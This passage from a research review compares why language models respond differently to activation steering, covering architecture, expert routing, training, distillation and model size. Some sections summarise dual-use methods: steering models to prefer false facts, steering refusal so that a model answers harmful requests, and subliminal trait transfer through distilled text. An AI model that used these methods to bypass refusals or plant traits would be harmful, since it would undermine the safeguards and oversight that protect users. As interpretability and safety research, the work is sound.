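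The other four rows make this explanation less convincing. Linear steering moved Phi by 61 to 90 points on free text, more than it moved Llama on three of the four traits, so linear vectors can work on Phi. In Llama, the curved method did worse than the linear one on humour, rudeness and excitement. Poor calibration might also explain the first four rows. Raval and colleagues set the length of the linear vector to 1, and strength settings are not comparable between the two methods, so the linear vector may have been too weak for Phi on those questions.

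Raval and colleagues also estimated how curved the activations were by comparing the distance between pairs of points along a fitted surface with the straight-line distance. Curvature differed between concepts, and in artificial data the curved method's advantage grew with curvature. But curvature would explain the gap between Llama and Phi only if Phi's activations for the same four behaviours were more curved than Llama's, and comparing concepts can't show whether they are.

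Curved methods adapt the change to each input, so they can also outperform straight ones for reasons unrelated to curvature. *MetaSteer* (2026) also adapts its intervention to the context, on the grounds that one vector cannot suit every input if the concept's representation varies. But Heyman and Vandeputte got large improvements with straight vectors, by adapting only the strength or by using a trained vector instead of the difference of means. A fair test of this view would therefore compare curved steering with the best straight vector for each model, and let both methods adjust their strength to the input.

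## The view that architecture sets susceptibility

On this view, models respond differently to the same relative dose because the layers that process an added vector differ in design.

### Where normalisation sits

Each of a layer's two blocks, the attention step and the per-token network, comes with at least one normalisation step, which rescales an activation to a standard length and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. If f is the block and N the normalisation, there are three common designs:

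Pre-norm: h_out = h_in + f(N(h_in))

Post-norm: h_out = N(h_in + f(h_in))

Peri-norm: h_out = h_in + N(f(N(h_in)))

The original transformer used post-norm. Pre-norm is now standard, and *Transforming Rank* (2026) gives Llama and DeepSeek as examples. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 as peri-norm.

In a pre-norm model, nothing rescales the residual stream until the end, so an added vector keeps its length while later blocks add their outputs to the stream. Post-norm rescales the stream after every block, which shrinks the vector too. If each block's output is as long as the stream and at right angles to it, their sum is √2 times as long as the stream. Rescaling then cuts the vector to 71% of its length, and after ten blocks only 3% remains. Peri-norm does not rescale the stream after each block but roughly fixes the length of each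 block's output, so a steering vector can change the output's direction but hardly its length.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains why activations get longer with depth in pre-norm models. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 in an independent random direction, the expected squared length after L layers is L, so the length is about √L. That would be about 4 after 16 layers and 8 after 64, so the same steering vector would be half as large relative to the activation at the later point. Growth can also be exponential, according to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), if each layer applies its own gain and the gains multiply. Models with different growth rates would need different steering strengths at the same depth, but calibration can correct for that.

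The growth is also uneven between tokens. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) compares pre-norm and post-norm models that gain layers during training. In the pre-norm model, the root mean square of the activation (which is proportional to its length) reached 11.5 for ordinary tokens and 425 for tokens such as document boundaries. If the same steering vector were added at every token, it would be 37 times smaller relative to the activation in the second group than in the first. In the post-norm model, both values stayed below 2.5.

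Normalisation can also weaken a vector at one point in the model. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that vectors trained for layers 23 and 24 did worse than those for neighbouring layers. Inserting a layer-24 vector just after the first normalisation step of layer 25, instead of before it, largely closed the gap. The learned weights in that step may partly explain this. Across 16 models, *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that the normalisation weights before the per-token network usually change strongly with depth, but not in Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 or a pre-norm Gemma. The same vector could therefore lose more strength at some depths, or in some models, than in others. But these weights are learned in training, so two models with the same architecture could also differ in this way.

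### Uneven activation lengths in Gemma

Aparin and Gaintseva found that activation lengths differ greatly between prompts across most of Gemma 2 9B's depth, but are fairly uniform at middle and later layers in Llama and Qwen models. They tentatively attribute the difference to the normalisation after each of Gemma's blocks.

That is plausible but untested, since Gemma was the only one of their seven models with this design. It also seems to conflict with a finding, cited in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, that peri-norm makes activation lengths more regular than pre-norm does. Both may be true, because lengths could grow smoothly from layer to layer and still differ between prompts. Measuring OLMo 2 in the same way would help settle the question.

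Keeping each activation's length constant does not by itself make steering stable, because the angle through which each token's activation turns also matters. When Aparin and Gaintseva restored the original length after adding the vector, the results were very similar to those of ordinary steering. Another length-preserving method, which turned every activation by a fixed angle, damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text much more at high strengths.

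### What attention heads copy

An attention head's attention pattern determines how much each token draws from each earlier token, and a separate set of weights determines what the head copies from them. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) tested which of these a steering vector acts through by steering refusal in one model from each of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For every token, they ran the model without steering, saved its attention patterns, and then ran it with steering but with the saved patterns in place. This reduced the steering effect by less than 9% on average. When they instead froze what the heads copied, the effect fell by 64%.

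If steering acts mainly through what heads copy, design choices that affect copying are the most likely to matter. Grouped-query attention makes several heads share the weights that determine what they copy, while full multi-head attention gives each head its own. Sharing leaves a steering vector fewer separate routes to later layers. Choices that affect only the attention patterns, such as how the model encodes token positions, should matter less. The study covers only one concept, however, and it can't show whether attention type makes a difference because all three models use grouped-query attention.

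### Where a persona enters the stream

Models also differ in which layers write a concept into the residual stream. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) built difference-of-means vectors for six personas, such as humorous and sycophantic, and compared each persona's direction across layers. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the direction changed gradually, shifted sharply after one attention layer, and then stayed almost constant. Adding a vector to that layer's attention output brought out the persona far more than adding one to most other outputs.

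The shift usually came at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen and layer 14 of 32 in Llama, or about 71% and 44% of the depth. Raj found that steering worked best at similar depths in the same two families, so the shift may help explain why their best layers differ. But both models are dense and pre-norm and use grouped-query attention, so none of those choices can explain why the shift comes so much later in Qwen.

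Gemma-3-12B showed several sharp shifts, and steering worked at six attention layers between 18 and 28. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, had no clear transition, and its best layer depended on the persona. Izawa and colleagues suggest that the cause may be Gemma's normalisation or its hybrid attention, which mixes layers that cover the whole text with layers that cover only nearby tokens. They also suggest that model size may be a factor, since both models are larger than the first two.

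Gemma was not hard to steer with a vector at a single layer, even though several of its layers write the concept. Its text stayed coherent even when the persona was at its strongest.

### Expert routing

The case for architecture is stronger in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model has many alternative per-token networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the activation by a matrix R and picks the experts with the highest scores, so a steering vector changes the scores as well:

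R(h + αv) = Rh + αRv

A small change in the experts' scores can matter a lot because the model either uses an expert or skips it. If four experts score 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0.3 and the model uses the top two, raising the third score by 0.2 swaps the second expert for the third. The token then passes through a network the model would not normally have used.

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, steered Mixtral while forcing it to keep the experts it would have chosen without steering. The average success rate of four steering methods rose from 9.5% to 51.8%. This is good evidence that routing can cause steering to fail, because the comparison changes only the routing within the same model.

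They also developed a method that removes the part of the vector that affects the router, so that Rv = 0, and corrects changes in routing at later layers. One test steered six models towards false facts. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model then preferred the false answer:

| Model | No steering | Standard steering | Difference of means, routing preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
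| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 25.5 | 48.5 | 76.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.5 | 31.0 | 80.5 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 19.5 | 26.5 | 81.0 |
| Phi-mini-MoE | 12.5 | 37.5 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.5 | 16.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 13.0 | 13.0 | 74.0 |

Standard steering moved the models by between 0 and 25 percentage points. With routing preserved, all six ended up between 74% and 87%, so the gaps between them became much smaller. But the last two columns use different vectors, and steering with preserved routing was far less precise. For neighbouring facts that should not have changed, the models still preferred the true answer in only 13.8% of cases, compared with 68.8% under standard steering and 85.0% without steering. The models may look alike in the last column partly because the intervention was so strong. On a test of truthfulness, average accuracy rose modestly, from 41.0% without steering to 42.2% with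 standard steering and 46.5% with the difference of means and preserved routing.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may be easier to steer by standard methods because some of its experts process every token regardless of routing. The evidence for this is weak. Phi-mini has no such experts but gained slightly more than DeepSeek in the table, and standard steering did not improve DeepSeek's truthfulness.

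In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) raised the router's scores for chosen experts instead of editing activations. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they sent colons in program code to the experts that usually process colons in clock times, and the share of digits in the text rose from 9% to 79%. Sending tokens to experts associated with religion made religious words seven times as likely as sending them to random experts did, but the text barely changed. The same comparison gave a factor of 3.2 in Qwen1.5-MoE and no effect in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Athmaram and colleagues also cite DeepSeek's always-active experts as a possible reason, but they describe the pattern across their four models as a correlation because the models differ in many other ways.

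Routing can't explain why Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B respond differently, since neither has a router.

### Recurrent models

Mamba and RWKV are recurrent models, which carry information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size state instead of using attention to retrieve it. They still have a residual stream, so ordinary steering is possible. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) expected the compressed state to make recurrent models easier to steer than transformers.

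"Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?" compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM 3B, a transformer pretrained on the same dataset. Both were fine-tuned on the same chat data, so this is close to a matched comparison of architectures. Mamba responded somewhat less to steering for many of the seven behaviours. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. RWKV-v5 7B also responded less than Llama 2 7B Chat on some behaviours, but its response was steadier, while Llama's sometimes reversed as steering strength increased. RWKV and Llama differ in training as well as architecture.

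The gap between Mamba and BTLM is small enough that a difference in dose could explain it. Paulo and colleagues noted that activation lengths differ considerably between models, but they used each model's raw vectors without scaling them to a common relative dose.

Recurrent models can be steered through their recurrent state as well as through the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues found that adding a vector to the state worked, and that steering both at once had slightly more effect than steering only one. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports that the combination did worse in Mamba-3, a newer design, where changing only the state produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials and changing both never did. Testing only the residual stream could therefore make a recurrent model look harder to steer than it is.

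### What a survey of released models can show

If architecture were the main cause, models with similar designs should respond similarly to steering. Da Silva and colleagues compared their results for up to 36 models by number of layers and attention heads, vocabulary size, width, attention type, activation function and context length, and found no clear pattern. The one exception was Gemma 2 9B, a distilled model whose early layers already gave one token a probability of almost 1.

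Their comparison covered only dense transformers and did not include normalisation placement as a factor. Even so, the results give little reason to think that placement determines how well steering works. OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 are both peri-norm, yet function vectors worked decently in OLMo 2, as they did in the first OLMo, and especially badly in Gemma 2 27B.

The survey by Da Silva and colleagues cannot isolate the effect of architecture, because developers change the design and the training together. The models with full multi-head attention were trained on at most 5 trillion tokens, while most of the models with grouped-query attention and a published token count were trained on at least 7 trillion. If one group had been easier to steer, either the attention type or the training could have been the cause. An opposite effect of training could also hide a real effect of attention type. The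 models also come from only 14 families, whose members share most design choices, so the survey contains far fewer independent designs than models.

Architecture can't be the whole explanation. A base model and its instruction-tuned version have the same architecture, yet Da Silva and colleagues found that function vectors worked better on average after post-training. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model, but Bodin and colleagues could steer refusal noticeably better in Tülu with some sets of examples.

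## The view that training and distillation set susceptibility

Architecture determines which operations a model performs, and training sets the weights. Two models with the same architecture can therefore learn different directions for the same concept, or respond differently when a vector moves their activations along that direction. This could explain the gap in steerability between Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Developers rarely publish weights from earlier stages of training, so much of the evidence comes from a few open projects that release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

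### When concepts become steerable during pretraining

She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, steered checkpoints of Crystal, an open model of about 7 billion parameters. They took a checkpoint every 15,000 training steps and tested each one on six emotions:

1. Fine-tune the checkpoint briefly on chat data. A base model can't hold a conversation, and when a user insulted one, it wrote about a New Zealand band's new album.
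2. Run it on pairs of short scenarios, one that evokes the target emotion and one that evokes a different emotion.
3. Subtract the two activations in each pair at the last token, and find the direction along which these differences vary most.
4. Add that direction at the top ten layers with a strength of 40, and have ChatGPT rate the emotion in the resulting text. Steered text from the finished chat model counts as a 10.

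Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, when the effect rose sharply. By then the model could already express anger when a prompt called for it, so it had learned the concept before steering worked. Fear also became steerable fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later, and steering towards them worked less well.

The activations changed over the same period. She and her colleagues measured how far activations on new scenarios lay along the vector for each emotion. For anger, the scores looked like noise at every layer during the first 48% of pretraining, but by 68% they were above 0.8 in the upper layers. The main direction of variation between paired scenarios also accounted for a growing share of the total variation. This fits the weak-signal view, with training as the reason the signal is weak in some models and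 clear in others.

The same happened with vectors that separate correct from incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions. Adding the vector lowered accuracy on all four question sets at early checkpoints and raised it at late ones, though on two of the sets it rose only at the last checkpoint.

The sharp rise for anger may exaggerate how suddenly the model changed. In the finished chat model, adding the happiness vector at the last seven layers with a strength of 40 left the reply neutral, while adding it at the last eleven made the reply ecstatic. If the response to steering is this steep, a gradual improvement in the vector could look like a sudden jump at a fixed strength. The strength was the same at every checkpoint, so any change in the norm of the activations would also have changed how large the added vector was relative to them.

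The model may also have had a direction before the 68% mark that this recipe failed to find, in which case a better vector might have worked earlier. She and her colleagues note that difference-of-means vectors can give similar alignment scores, but they leave the effect on steering to future work.

General ability is a less likely explanation, because the fine-tuned checkpoints' accuracy on a set of hard science questions barely changed around the point where anger became steerable. Accuracy was 43.0% at 63% of pretraining and 43.9% at 70%, though it rose to 46.8% by 78%.

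She and colleagues found similar alignment patterns in Amber, another open 7B model, although their steering curves are for Crystal. Steering was most effective at a strength of about 10 in Crystal-based models and about 3 in Amber. Both models have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so neither depth nor width explains the difference. Activation length might explain it, but She and colleagues did not compare it between the models.

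These results show that steerability can change greatly while the architecture stays the same. They are weaker evidence about differences between finished models, because nearly all of those have had much more training than an early Crystal checkpoint. More training also might not keep helping. Da Silva and colleagues speculate that the very large number of tokens used to train recent models could affect how interpretable their mechanisms are, but did not test this.

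### A second stage of pretraining

Many recent models go through a second, shorter stage of pretraining on higher-quality text, with a much lower learning rate (smaller changes to the weights at each step). When Da Silva and colleagues applied the output matrix to each layer, they found that in several models the answer's probability stayed low through most of the layers and then rose sharply near the end. They suspected that the second stage of pretraining causes this pattern. The pattern hurts DoLa, which compares the last layer with an earlier one, because the earlier layers contain little useful information about the answer.

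Da Silva and colleagues tested whether the second stage of training causes the late rise in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They found no significant difference between the checkpoints at the end of the first and second stages, and the late rise was already present after 100 billion tokens, very early in the first stage. So the second stage did not cause the rise in OLMo, though they note that testing one model is not enough to rule out the hypothesis.

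The test added no vectors to the checkpoints, so it is only indirectly relevant to linear steering. A late rise in the answer's probability doesn't mean steering fails, because function vectors often work at layers where the output matrix cannot yet decode the answer.

### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version holds architecture and pretraining constant. In the survey by Da Silva and colleagues, post-training made function vectors work better but task vectors work worse. Function vectors improved most where the base model did badly and when the vector included many attention heads. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may spread the information needed for a task over more of the model.

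The scoring may explain part of the reversal, because it also counts answers the model would get right without steering. If post-training helps a model guess the task from a bare question, its function-vector score rises even if the vector contributes nothing. A task vector overwrites the activation at one layer, which may discard some of that benefit.

Nadaf also found that instruction tuning helped function vectors, but by very different amounts in different families. The table gives the change in steered accuracy from the base model to the instruction-tuned one, in percentage points:

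| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter of a word | +42.0 | +13.5 | +15.0 |
| Colour of an object | +36.3 | +5.3 | +11.0 |
| Category of a thing | +32.7 | −0.5 | +12.0 |
| Word spelled backwards | +15.7 | +30.8 | +0.7 |
| English to Spanish | +4.9 | +0.8 | −2.1 |
| Average of all 12 tasks | +21.2 | +8.8 | +7.4 |

Accuracy rose in 34 of the 36 combinations of task and model, so the average does not depend on a few unusual tasks. The change was also large enough that comparisons between families can depend on whether a study uses base or chat models. On naming categories, for example, base Gemma leads base Llama by 81 points, but adding the changes in the table would cut that lead to about 48 points for the chat models.

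Gemma had little room to improve on that task, which may be why its accuracy hardly changed. The figures are also accuracies under steering rather than gains over the same model unsteered, so they may partly reflect better unsteered answers. Still, steering also generally worked less well on base models in the tool-calling experiments described earlier.

The word "base" also means different things in different model families. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), which steered seven instruction-tuned models towards using analogies, groups them by when instruction data entered their training. Gemma 2's pretraining excluded this data, Qwen 2.5's included it, and Llama 3.1's was in between. A base Qwen 2.5 model has therefore already had some of the training that Gemma 2 gets only after pretraining.

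If that timing determined how much instruction tuning helps steering, Gemma should gain the most, because its base model has seen no instructions. But in Nadaf's results, Llama gained more than twice as much as Gemma. Gemma's smaller gain could still be a ceiling effect, since it did well on some tasks before instruction tuning. The three families also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of timing.

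### Two branches of post-training in OLMo 3

Post-training has several stages, and comparing only the first and last models cannot show which stage matters. OLMo 3 7B is useful because its developers released a checkpoint after each stage. It has two branches, Instruct, which is trained to chat, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and Think, which is trained to reason at length about mathematics, code and science. Each branch is trained first on example answers, then with preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning.

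In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) steered seven of these checkpoints for honesty and tested them on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas in which honesty often conflicts with other values. Each model answered yes or no, and Clark counted how many answers steering reversed. The score, out of 100, rises with reversals in the intended direction and falls with reversals in the wrong direction and with changed answers to control questions, such as whether to choose blue or red as a favourite colour.

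| OLMo 3 7B checkpoint | Score | Honesty answers reversed | Control answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0 | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Instruct, after example answers | 1.8 | 5.3% | 24.1% |
| Instruct, after preference training | 0.6 | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Instruct, final | 0.3 | 2.5% | 20.6% |
| Think, after example answers | 4.2 | 9.6% | 12.3% |
| Think, after preference training | 1.2 | 3.6% | 9.2% |
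| Think, final | 6.4 | 14.5% | 22.5% |

Clark concludes that safety training makes a model harder to steer, while training on reasoning keeps it steerable. Clark proposes that safety training reduces steerability by adding filters near the output that block attempts to change the model's persona.

But preference training lowered the score by about 70% in both branches, including the one that focuses on reasoning, so the drop seems more likely to come from preference training in general than from safety data. The branches diverged only at the last stage, when the score halved in Instruct and rose about fivefold in Think.

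All of these scores are small. When Clark trained models with three random seeds, the standard deviation between seeds was typically 5 to 7 points, about as large as the whole range in the table. The spread might be smaller in OLMo, where the scores are lower, but a difference between 0.6 and 0.3 means very little. Steering also reversed a larger share of control answers than of honesty answers at every stage, which means that much of its effect was not specific to honesty.

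Clark's method also differs from adding a vector. Clark trains a change to some of the model's weight matrices, so that a layer computes:

output = h · W′(α)ᵀ

Here W′(α) is the original matrix with some of its internal directions rotated and rescaled by an amount that depends on α. The change to the output therefore depends on the activation h, and a model could respond well to this method and badly to a fixed vector, or the reverse. Clark tested ordinary activation addition on other models but does not report it for OLMo 3. Activation addition scored 0.0 in all four Gemma 3 models. But difference-of-means vectors changed the style of Gemma 3's summaries quite easily, so the dilemmas seem to be an unusually hard test for added vectors.

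The results for Tülu 3 8B are another reason to doubt that safety data make models hard to steer in general. Tülu trained on safety data from WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot, the same three sources used for the Instruct branch. Yet Bodin and colleagues changed Tülu's refusals with success rates above 0.9 using vectors built from any of the three. In their tests with examples selected by statistical scores, making Tülu refuse harmless requests worked almost every time (0.983 to 1.000), while making it answer harmful ones was less consistent. Safety training might therefore make steering harder mainly in the direction it opposes. The comparison with the Instruct branch is loose because refusal and honesty are different targets and the two studies measured success differently.

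### Distillation from a teacher's probabilities

In the original sense of distillation, a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for the next token. Ordinary pretraining minimises −log P_S(x), where P_S is the student's probability for the token x that actually comes next. Distillation minimises this instead:

−Σ_x P_T(x) · log P_S(x)

P_T is the teacher's probability, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose a text says "the weather is sunny" and the teacher, given "the weather is", assigns 50% to "sunny", 30% to "cold" and 20% to "nice". Ordinary training rewards only "sunny" on this example, while distillation teaches the student all three probabilities.

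Distillation could make a model easier or harder to steer. The student gets more information about the alternative tokens at each step, which might give it clearer directions for them. But it also has to imitate a larger model with fewer numbers per activation, so it might mix concepts together more.

The best-known case is Gemma 2 9B, the exception in the survey by Da Silva and colleagues. They link distillation to the model's unusual early layers, where the output matrix already gives one token a probability of almost 1.

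The design of Gemma 2 could also be responsible. The model uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. An early activation is still close to the embedding of the token the model has just read, so the matrix may give that token a very high score, with or without distillation. Gemma 2 also has extra normalisation steps (see the section on architecture), which could change the scores at early layers. The analysis didn't add a steering vector, so the odd result is not in itself evidence that the model is hard to steer.

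A comparison within the family avoids some of these problems. The Gemma Team (2024), in *Gemma 2*, reports that only the two smaller models learned from a teacher during pretraining:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Distilled | Distilled | From scratch |
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 8 trillion | 13 trillion |
| Layers | 26 | 42 | 46 |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 16 | 32 |
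| Numbers per activation | 2,304 | 3,584 | 4,608 |

All three models have the same normalisation, attention pattern and shared token table. The 27B model should therefore have the same odd early layers as the 9B model if they come from the design, but not if they come from distillation. Applying the output matrix to the 27B model's early layers would test this with little compute.

The comparison does not support the idea that distillation harms steering. Function vectors did especially badly in the undistilled 27B model. According to Google's *Gemma explained*, that model was the teacher of the other two, so the students were apparently easier to steer with function vectors than their teacher. Other methods also worked well on the distilled 2B model in ASTEER and on the distilled 9B model in tests by Wu, Zhao and Chen.

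This does not show that distillation helps, because the 27B model is also larger and had more training. The chat models are even harder to compare because the Gemma Team fine-tuned them mostly on responses written by a larger teacher model, so even the 27B chat model learned from another model's text. Only the base versions separate cleanly into distilled and undistilled models.

A better comparison would run the same steering tests on two models that differ only in whether they were distilled. The Gemma Team trained such a pair to measure how distillation affects ability. Both were 2B models trained on 500 billion tokens. The one trained from scratch averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks, and the one trained with a 7B teacher averaged 67.7.

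### Distillation from a teacher's text

"Distillation" can also mean fine-tuning a model on text that another model wrote. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models this way. It taught Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters to reason by fine-tuning them on the output of R1, a large model that reasons at length before answering.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, steered three reasoning models (a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 1.5 and 14 billion). They collected the models' reasoning on 500 tasks and had GPT-4o label each passage by behaviour, such as backtracking (abandoning an approach to try another), expressing uncertainty or testing an example. For each behaviour, they subtracted the average activation over all the text from the average over the passages with that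 label. They then scaled each vector to the length of the average activation at its layer, so the relative dose was about 1 in every model.

In all three R1-Distill models, adding a behaviour's steering vector made that behaviour more common on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made the behaviour less common. In a sample of tasks, ordinary Qwen and Llama models backtracked and expressed uncertainty less than the R1-Distill models, and wrote about half as many sentences. So linear steering works on behaviours that the R1-Distill models learned largely from a teacher model's text.

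The three models differed in where steering was most promising. Venhoff and colleagues used a gradient-based estimate to choose the layers where the vector would most change the next-token predictions. They chose layer 12 of 32 (38% of the depth) for every behaviour in the Llama model, and layers at 50–64% of the depth in the Qwen models, depending on the behaviour. Raj found a similar gap between ordinary Llama and Qwen models, with the best layers earlier in Llama. The best place to steer therefore seems to depend more on the original model than on the teacher the three models shared.

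The experiment doesn't show whether distillation made the models more or less steerable, because Venhoff and colleagues steered only the distilled versions. The original models would be hard to test with the same method. They rarely backtrack, so their own text would provide few examples, and a weak vector might then make a model seem to resist steering. Researchers could instead add the distilled model's vector to the original, which has the same number of layers and the same activation size.

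In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) steered the length of the reasoning instead. They took activations at the marker where reasoning begins and subtracted the average for the easiest mathematics questions from the average for harder ones. The vectors for four levels of difficulty pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity around 0.99) and were longer for harder questions. Subtracting the average of these four vectors shortened the models' reasoning, largely by raising the logit of the token that ends it, and did not change the length of the final answer.

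This worked in R1-Distill-Qwen models and also in QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model that did not learn from R1. The direction for reasoning length therefore doesn't depend on R1's text, and may also appear in Qwen models that learn to reason in other ways. Sheng and colleagues say they have not established whether it appears in reasoning models built on other model families.

They also report that steering at a moderate positive strength raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests. The gain was 0.6 points in the 1.5B distilled model, 1.9 in the 7B, 2.4 in the 14B and 1.7 in the 32B, compared with 0.5 in QwQ-32B. These gains depend on how much each model benefits from longer reasoning, so they don't rank the models by steerability. Steering could make a model reason for much longer without getting any more answers right.

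### Steering vectors that pass from teacher to student

Training on a teacher's text can also transfer unintended traits. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up its teacher's preference from text that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student does this by learning the teacher's steering vector.

In the key experiment, a difference-of-means vector steered the teacher towards a trait while it wrote the training text. The student then trained on that text with no vector added. Afterwards, the student's activations in later layers had shifted in much the same direction as the steered teacher's. They matched that teacher better than one steered by a random vector or by the vector for another trait. The student also predicted the steered text better than the original model did. This happened for every trait, so training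 in effect added the vector to the student's weights.

However, the trait did not always appear in the student's writing. It transferred well when adding the vector directly worked well, and badly when adding the vector had little effect. This suggests that an ineffective vector stays ineffective whether the shift is added directly or learned in training. For such traits, the difficulty would lie in how the model responds to the shift, and training on the teacher's text would not remove it.

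The correlation is across traits, so it does not directly explain why models differ, but it suggests one way distillation could matter. A student that has learned its teacher's vector has moved along that direction before anyone steers it. Adding the vector again might have less effect because the trait is already strong, or it might make the text incoherent. In either case, the student would look harder to steer towards the trait, and easier to steer away from it, than the model it started from. Measuring the full response curve before and after distillation would test this.

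## The view that larger models correct for steering

Unlike the explanations so far, this one gives model size a role of its own. On this view, more capable models are better at recovering from a disturbance, so a concept appears in their output only at a higher steering strength. If the text still breaks down at the same strength, the range of strengths that work gets narrower, and in a capable enough model it disappears. The correction could be visible, with the model writing that it has gone off topic and starting again, or silent, with later layers offsetting the added vector.

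### Early comparisons of size

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about refusal. The largest effect at any layer fell with size, and they fitted a curve to it:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

Here x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B and 0.08 for the 70B, so almost the entire drop is between the two smaller models. A curve with three adjustable constants can fit nearly any three falling points, so the good fit is not evidence of a general law. Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it. But they did not scale the vectors to the length of the activations, so steering may have had less effect on the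 larger models simply because the vectors were shorter relative to their activations.

*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) found no such drop between Llama 3 8B and 70B. The peak effect was the same in both, and steering worked at strengths up to 2 in the smaller model and up to 6 in the larger one. The 70B curve looked like the 8B curve stretched along the strength axis, as it would if the same strength were smaller relative to the larger model's activations. The wider range may therefore be only weak evidence that larger models correct for steering.

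Their evidence on side effects is mixed. Coherence fell more slowly in the 70B model as steering strength increased. But at a strength of 2, vectors built from 89 examples lowered the 70B model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 8.4% and slightly raised the 8B model's.

### Restarts in Llama 3.3 70B

The best evidence for visible correction comes from McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, and added a sparse autoencoder feature for an unrelated topic at every token of the answer. For each feature, they looked for the strength at which the model's first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. A judge model split each response into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started over, and scored each attempt.

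In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions. The model began to describe standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, although the second still included an odd reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its responses, and in 3.8% it restarted and improved. Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models restarted and improved in under 1% of responses. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so the steering caused the restarts. The restarts don't depend on sparse autoencoders, because vectors built from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6% in the 70B model.

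These figures measure recovery after steering has already worked. McKenzie and colleagues set the strength so that first attempts would be about equally bad in every model, so the experiment can't show whether the larger model has a narrower working range. More than 96% of the 70B model's responses did not recover in this way, so restarts alone can't explain large differences in steerability. Silent recovery would not count towards the 3.8%. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge to detect it, but dropped it because it gave high scores to many responses that people rated poorly.

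### Noticing the problem and staying on topic

A model might restart its answer because it detects the added vector, or only because the text it has written so far is off topic. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and had the same model continue them as its own answers, without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. With steering, the model restarted on the same questions in only 2–3% of cases, and about half of those restarts helped. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes a successful restart less likely.

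The other control tests why the text stays on topic after a restart, even though the vector is still being added. One explanation is that a model tends to continue in the same vein as its recent text. McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text in 447 episodes:

| Steered text | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| No on-topic text before it | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
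| The model's own text after a restart | 54.5 |

An on-topic passage of the same length raised the score by 21.8 points, and the model's own restart raised it by 45.8. Recent on-topic text therefore explains about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from the wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism. Selection could also explain part of it, because they define an episode of resistance as one in which the last attempt scores higher than the first. The third row therefore probably leaves out failed restarts, while the second row has no such filter.

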